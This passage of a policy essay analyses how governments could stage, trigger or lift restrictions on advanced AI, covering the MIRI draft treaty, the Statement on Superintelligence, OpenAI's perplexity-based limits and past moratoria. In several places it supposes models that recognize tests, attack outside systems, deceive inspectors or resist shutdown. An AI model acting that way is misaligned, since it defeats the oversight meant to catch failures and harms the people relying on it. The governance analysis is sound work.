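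| What happens in use | Monitoring after release; incident reporting; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether developers are telling the truth | Access to documents for the public (redacted) and regulators (in full); power for courts to compare developers' documents; protection for whistleblowers |

As of February 2025, by one count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures, while Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a public institute. California and New York have since passed laws requiring incident reporting.

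One objection to reporting rules is that they would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reported information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their answer is mostly right, although officials can misread a report, and a frightening but unusual incident may get more attention than it deserves. Casper and colleagues also describe the burden of process rules as light. That is fair for registering a model, but an independent assessment can take several people months.

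The standard that Bommasani and colleagues proposed also applies to loosening rules. If hard-to-reverse policies need strong evidence, then so does allowing anyone to download a very powerful model, which is about as hard to reverse as any policy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with guidance from over 100 independent experts, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry. A press release carried by AAP says it highlights "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. These commitments suit people who disagree about what AI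 will be able to do, because someone who expects the dangerous ability never to appear loses little by agreeing to a response.

### Policies that make sense either way

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development but support policies that would help even if existential risk were negligible. The reader who criticized them added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Incident reporting meets both conditions. A growing record of use with few serious incidents helps a developer show that a claimed solution works, and if it doesn't work, reports may reveal the problem while it is still small.

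A government with skilled evaluators could confirm a real alignment solution sooner, and so avoid keeping a strict rule longer than necessary. It would also be less likely to accept a false solution. Building the ability to test models takes years, so it makes sense to start before anyone announces a solution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, likewise calls for policymakers to support more transparency and reporting systems that generate evidence.

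People who disagree about AI risk can all support these policies, but the policies may not be sufficient. Incident reports are written only after something has happened, and the first incident with a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. According to Gardels, one AI chief executive told Russell that governments will not step in until there is a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and considered this the best case because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. If *L* could be that large, a government should keep its restriction while it collects evidence.

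### How a staged loosening would work

A government can loosen a rule in steps instead of either keeping it or dropping it entirely. It can start where a mistake would do the least damage and use each step to learn whether the next is safe. Suppose officials are 80% sure that a model is aligned with its developer's intentions. The losses in this table are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Loss if the model is misaligned | Probability needed |
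|---|---|---|
| A few approved firms use the model under close monitoring | 3 times the gain | 75% |
| The public uses it on the developer's servers | 19 times the gain | 95% |
| Anyone may download it | 199 times the gain | 99.5% |

The officials can approve the first stage immediately. Suppose the firms then use the model for a year without a serious failure, and such a year is five times as likely with an aligned model as with a misaligned one. The odds that the model is aligned rise from 4:1 to 20:1, a probability of just over 95%, which is enough for the second stage. Allowing downloads would require further evidence that is about ten times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one.

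Each permission should expire on a set date unless the developer shows that it is still justified. Without an expiry date, the government would have to win a political fight to revoke the permission, possibly against thousands of businesses that use the model. Officials should also decide in advance which failures would return the model to an earlier stage, because they will be under pressure to excuse a failure once it has happened.

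The American government's request to limit GPT-5.6 shows that governments can quickly arrange something like a staged loosening of limits. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI first gave the model only to "trusted partners", to allow an assessment of its abilities, and launched it to the public on July 9. A staged loosening based on alignment would need evidence about more than the model's abilities.

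A year without incidents would be much weaker evidence if the model could tell that it was in a trial period. With superintelligence, there may also be no safe first stage, because a system that could overpower the people monitoring it would be nearly as dangerous with ten users as with ten million. *L* would then be enormous from the start, and officials would need almost all of their evidence before anyone switched the system on.

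## Conditions for lifting a ban or pause

A government that bans superintelligence until developers can build it safely must also decide how the ban would end. A complete condition for lifting the ban specifies what developers must show, who judges the evidence, how the judges reach a decision, and whether the ban returns if something goes wrong. Most proposals describe the evidence in a sentence or two and leave out much of the rest.

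### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), they want a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" most scientists agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. They did not say who would decide whether these conditions were met, or whether the ban could be reimposed. Under the wording "not lifted before", a government could also keep the ban after both conditions were met.

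Whether there is a consensus can depend on who is counted. Suppose 85% of 1,000 machine-learning researchers accept an alignment method, but only 40% of 200 specialists in AI safety do. If the law requires 80% acceptance, the method passes when only the machine-learning researchers vote but fails, with 77.5%, when both groups do. The specialists probably know more about how such methods fail, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried about AI. Requiring a large majority in each group would keep the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

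The wording of the question matters just as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. A rule that ended a ban once most researchers put that chance below 10% would therefore have ended it in 2023, when nobody had a method for aligning superintelligence. It would be better to ask scientists whether a named method would keep a specified system under control. A consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely would still be partly a prediction about what companies and governments will do, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

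Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about the public, because a developer with perfect safety measures would still have to wait if the public said no.

Consent is separate from safety because people can reasonably refuse a change that would not injure them. In Finland, the safety authority reviews the design of a nuclear waste repository, but the local council can veto the site whatever the authority finds. The council of Eurajoki voted to accept a repository in 2000. A superintelligence that never disobeyed anyone would still change who held power and what work people did, and scientists have no authority to accept those changes on everyone's behalf.

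Along with the Statement, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The 5% figure doesn't show that the other 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", as the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said, because people who rejected the status quo may have been undecided or may have wanted a race with some regulation. The poll is decent evidence that a safety condition is popular, but it can't show whether the same people would consent to development once scientists agreed. A vote in an elected legislature, after scientists had published their findings, would be a clearer test, though it would represent only one country.

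### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a full draft of an international ban led by the United States and China. Its limits depend on the number of computing operations in a training run. Runs below 10²² operations need no permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Countries must prohibit larger runs and further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations.

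Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The upper limit of 10²⁴ is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computing, and California's transparency law applies only above 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, three years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 27 times as many today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms.

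An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It makes new decisions only by consensus, and either member can veto what the technical staff propose. The head of the technical staff can change the computing limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Tightening the rules in an emergency is therefore much easier than permanently loosening them.

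No article in the draft sets conditions for ending the halt. The agreement has no end date, with a review conference every three years. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large clusters of chips. Other countries may still act against it, by force as a last resort, if it tries to build superintelligence.

Outside the articles, Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would have a several-year record of solving problems in their field, and there would be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also have strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentrated power and international stability. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about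 misalignment, but they think these other problems would remain even if researchers solved alignment quickly, and that leaders would want years or longer to deal with them. They point out that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

Each extra condition for lifting a ban could prolong it. If governments had to solve unemployment first, the ban could outlast a technical solution to misalignment by decades. Someone who supports the ban only because of misalignment should therefore want the conditions about jobs in a separate law, where failing to meet them would not keep the ban in place.

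Critics who would rather build more capable AI slowly, under supervision, say the agreement has no plan for ending the halt. It restricts the models and research that people would use to solve alignment, so it may delay the work meant to end the halt. Some of these critics have also run war games in which such halts often broke down. Defenders answer that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules. Once developers produce credible safety cases, that body can approve them, and by then its members will know much more than anyone does now about what to require. The draft also lets the technical staff permit larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations.

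The defenders are right that nobody can write the final test today. But giving the Council power to end the halt does not require it to consider a safety case or explain a refusal. If each member independently had an 80% chance of accepting a sound case, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 64% with two members and 33% with five. A government could also withhold its consent to win trade concessions.

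### Approving further steps

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting development) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know whether someone is training a large model, while those approving a step need to judge whether the model is safe, which probably requires seeing secret algorithms. Countries that distrust each other may refuse to share these algorithms. Carlsmith also worries that joint approval would concentrate AI development in fewer hands.

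Governments could halt AI development first and work out later how to approve further steps. Carlsmith accepts that this may be worthwhile if the danger is extreme. But governments will need an approval process quickly if people start to get around the halt, and he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt that has no serious plan for approving further development.

Carlsmith would also let the standard for approval change with circumstances. He warns against insisting on formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus, because delay can be dangerous too. Suppose a supervised project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now and a 1% chance if launched after another year of safety work. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a secret project with a 30% risk of catastrophe finishes first during that year, and that launching the supervised project now would prevent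 this. The total risk from waiting is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%, compared with 2% from launching now.

A rule that allows lower safety standards because of a rival should require evidence that the rival exists, since anyone who wants to proceed can say one is close. Around 1960, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead.

### Pauses that begin with a trigger

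A conditional pause takes effect only when a model crosses a stated threshold. For example, it might begin when a model can reliably do 80% of the tasks it would need to copy itself to other computers. The developer would then have to stop development until it could show that its models would not cause harm through that capability. The condition for lifting the pause therefore depends on what triggered it.

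Supporters also point out that a later pause gives alignment researchers more capable models to study. It doesn't stop anything companies are already doing, and people who doubt that AI will become dangerous can accept it because they expect it never to be triggered.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should stop development well before that point. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. OpenAI's recent underestimate of the model that attacked Hugging Face supports their concern, since a trigger based on the company's own estimate would probably have come too late. Supporters of a conditional pause can reduce this risk by setting the trigger low, but a lower trigger brings their policy closer to an immediate pause.

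MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research proposes starting with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop AI projects around the world. MIRI expects people will need to use it for a long halt, but argues that governments could build it before they agree to one. Supporters of a conditional pause should want an off switch too, because a trigger achieves nothing if nobody can enforce the pause. Building it takes years, so the work would have to start before a model met the trigger condition.

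### The proposals of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that they demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to remove the limits.

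Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), had proposed measuring progress toward such limits by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Roughly speaking, a model that gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

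Pachocki also expects that as perplexity falls further, the main methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will recognize tests more often. If he is right, developers' evidence for raising a limit will get weaker as they approach the limit.

The measure itself is flawed because it depends on how a model divides text into pieces, called tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) of 1.5 per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their errors per token are 1.2 and 1.0, so the second model looks better although it isn't. Companies could fix this by measuring the error per character.

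Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The measure describes a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning, which Hubinger considers the training most likely to produce dangerous misalignment.

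Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Capability rose about 52% as fast among open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies under a cap put all their effort into later training.

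Companies could at best use perplexity to decide when to stop, and they would still need a rule for when to continue. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence that would pass its monitoring check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The criticism is fair as applied to what OpenAI published, because a company could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. But it is too harsh on the underlying idea, since a limit that rises only with evidence would stop a developer who had none.

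### How earlier moratoria ended

Scientists and governments have suspended other risky activities on conditions.

| Restriction | What would end it | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Leading biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health | Most experiments could resume after February 1975, with safeguards |
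| US funding for some gain-of-function research, October 2014 | A new policy for reviewing such research | Federal officials | The pause ended in December 2017; a new one began in May 2025 |
| New nuclear reactors in California, 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste | The state's energy commission, subject to the legislature | Still in force in 2025 |

Biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. Seven months later they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions matched to the risk of each kind of experiment, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The moratorium ended quickly because the people who wanted to resume could create the safeguards themselves and start with the safest experiments. They were also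 judging their own work, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months until a panel of local residents had examined them. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards.

Gain-of-function research can make viruses more dangerous or help them spread. In 2014, the US paused funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Officials could end the pause by completing their own review and adopting a policy. They did so after three years, but scientists still disagreed about whether the research was worth the risk. President Trump, who distrusted the policy, suspended funding again in 2025.

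California's law, section 25524.2 of the Public Resources Code, has the most carefully designed procedure of the three. The energy commission must find that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The statute does not require a working disposal site. After the commission reports its finding, either house of the legislature has 100 legislative days to reject it by majority vote, giving reasons. If either house does so, the commission reconsiders. If it reaches the same conclusion, both houses must pass a statute to overturn it.

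Nobody has been able to use that procedure to lift the ban. The federal government is responsible for disposing of the waste but has never opened a permanent site for it, and California's power companies cannot open one themselves. Federal officials had little reason to hurry for California's sake.

An alignment method is more like the biologists' safeguards, because the developers who want to proceed can work on it. They cannot produce public consent or a globally monitored project alone, which makes those conditions more like the waste site. A ban that requires all three would probably last much longer than one that requires only the method. But a restriction's length is a poor guide to whether its condition was wise. The gain-of-function pause ended fairly soon without resolving the danger, and California may have been right to insist on a solution for its waste.

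### A specimen condition

A group of nine countries that had banned training above a fixed limit could adopt the following condition. The numbers are illustrative.

1. A developer may apply to train models up to the next limit, one step above the current one.
2. Before training each of four successively more capable models within the current limit, the developer must have registered predictions of how often it would misbehave. Independent assessors must confirm the predictions. They must also find at least 90% of the flaws that another team has planted in the latest model.
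3. The assessors' finding stands unless three countries reject it within six months and give reasons. The assessors then reconsider. If they reach the same finding, six countries must reject it to overturn it.
4. Once the finding stands, legislatures in six of the nine countries must consent to the step.
5. Permission lasts two years. The models stay in facilities that inspectors can shut down, and nobody may publish them. If a model attacks an outside system, deceives inspectors or resists shutdown, the old limit returns automatically until a new application succeeds.

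A developer might claim success with a method that doesn't work. If the method has a 40% chance of predicting each model's behavior correctly, it has only a 2.6% chance of doing so for four models in a row. But if 20 developers with equally bad methods apply, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Also requiring methods to pass the search for planted flaws cuts that chance to about 5%, if the search independently passes 10% of bad methods.

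However, the checks may not be independent, because a model that recognized every test could pass them all. Lifting a ban by mistake could also be worse than lifting one model's restrictions by mistake, because algorithms and hardware may have improved during the ban. *We're Not Ready* warns that ending a pause because of attractive but insufficient safeguards could bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. Raising the limit in steps reduces this danger, provided that each step accounts for the improvements in algorithms and hardware.

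The specimen also prevents any one government from vetoing the safety finding forever. Three countries can delay it, but they have to explain why, and after that they need three more to agree with them. The United States and China might refuse to join on these terms, which is a good reason for MIRI's draft to give each of them a veto. A compromise would let either country block a step for two years at a time if it published its reasons with each renewal. A determined government could keep renewing its block, but it would have to keep defending its position. Legislatures could still withhold consent indefinitely, as they should be able to if consent is to mean anything. In countries without free elections, though, a legislature's vote would be poor evidence of what the public wanted.

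Suppose a model breaks into another company's computers eight months after approval. The old limit returns that day, without a vote, and hospitals and businesses go back to the previous approved model. Inspectors can enforce this because nobody has published the new model. The developer has a strong reason to hide the attack, so inspectors need their own access to its records, and employees who report it need legal protection. The council should also investigate whether a competitor provoked the failure.

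None of this would help with a model that could stop people from shutting it down, so the countries would need nearly all their evidence before anyone trained one. Nobody yet knows how capable a model would have to be to do that, so the steps would have to be small well before anyone expected to reach that level.
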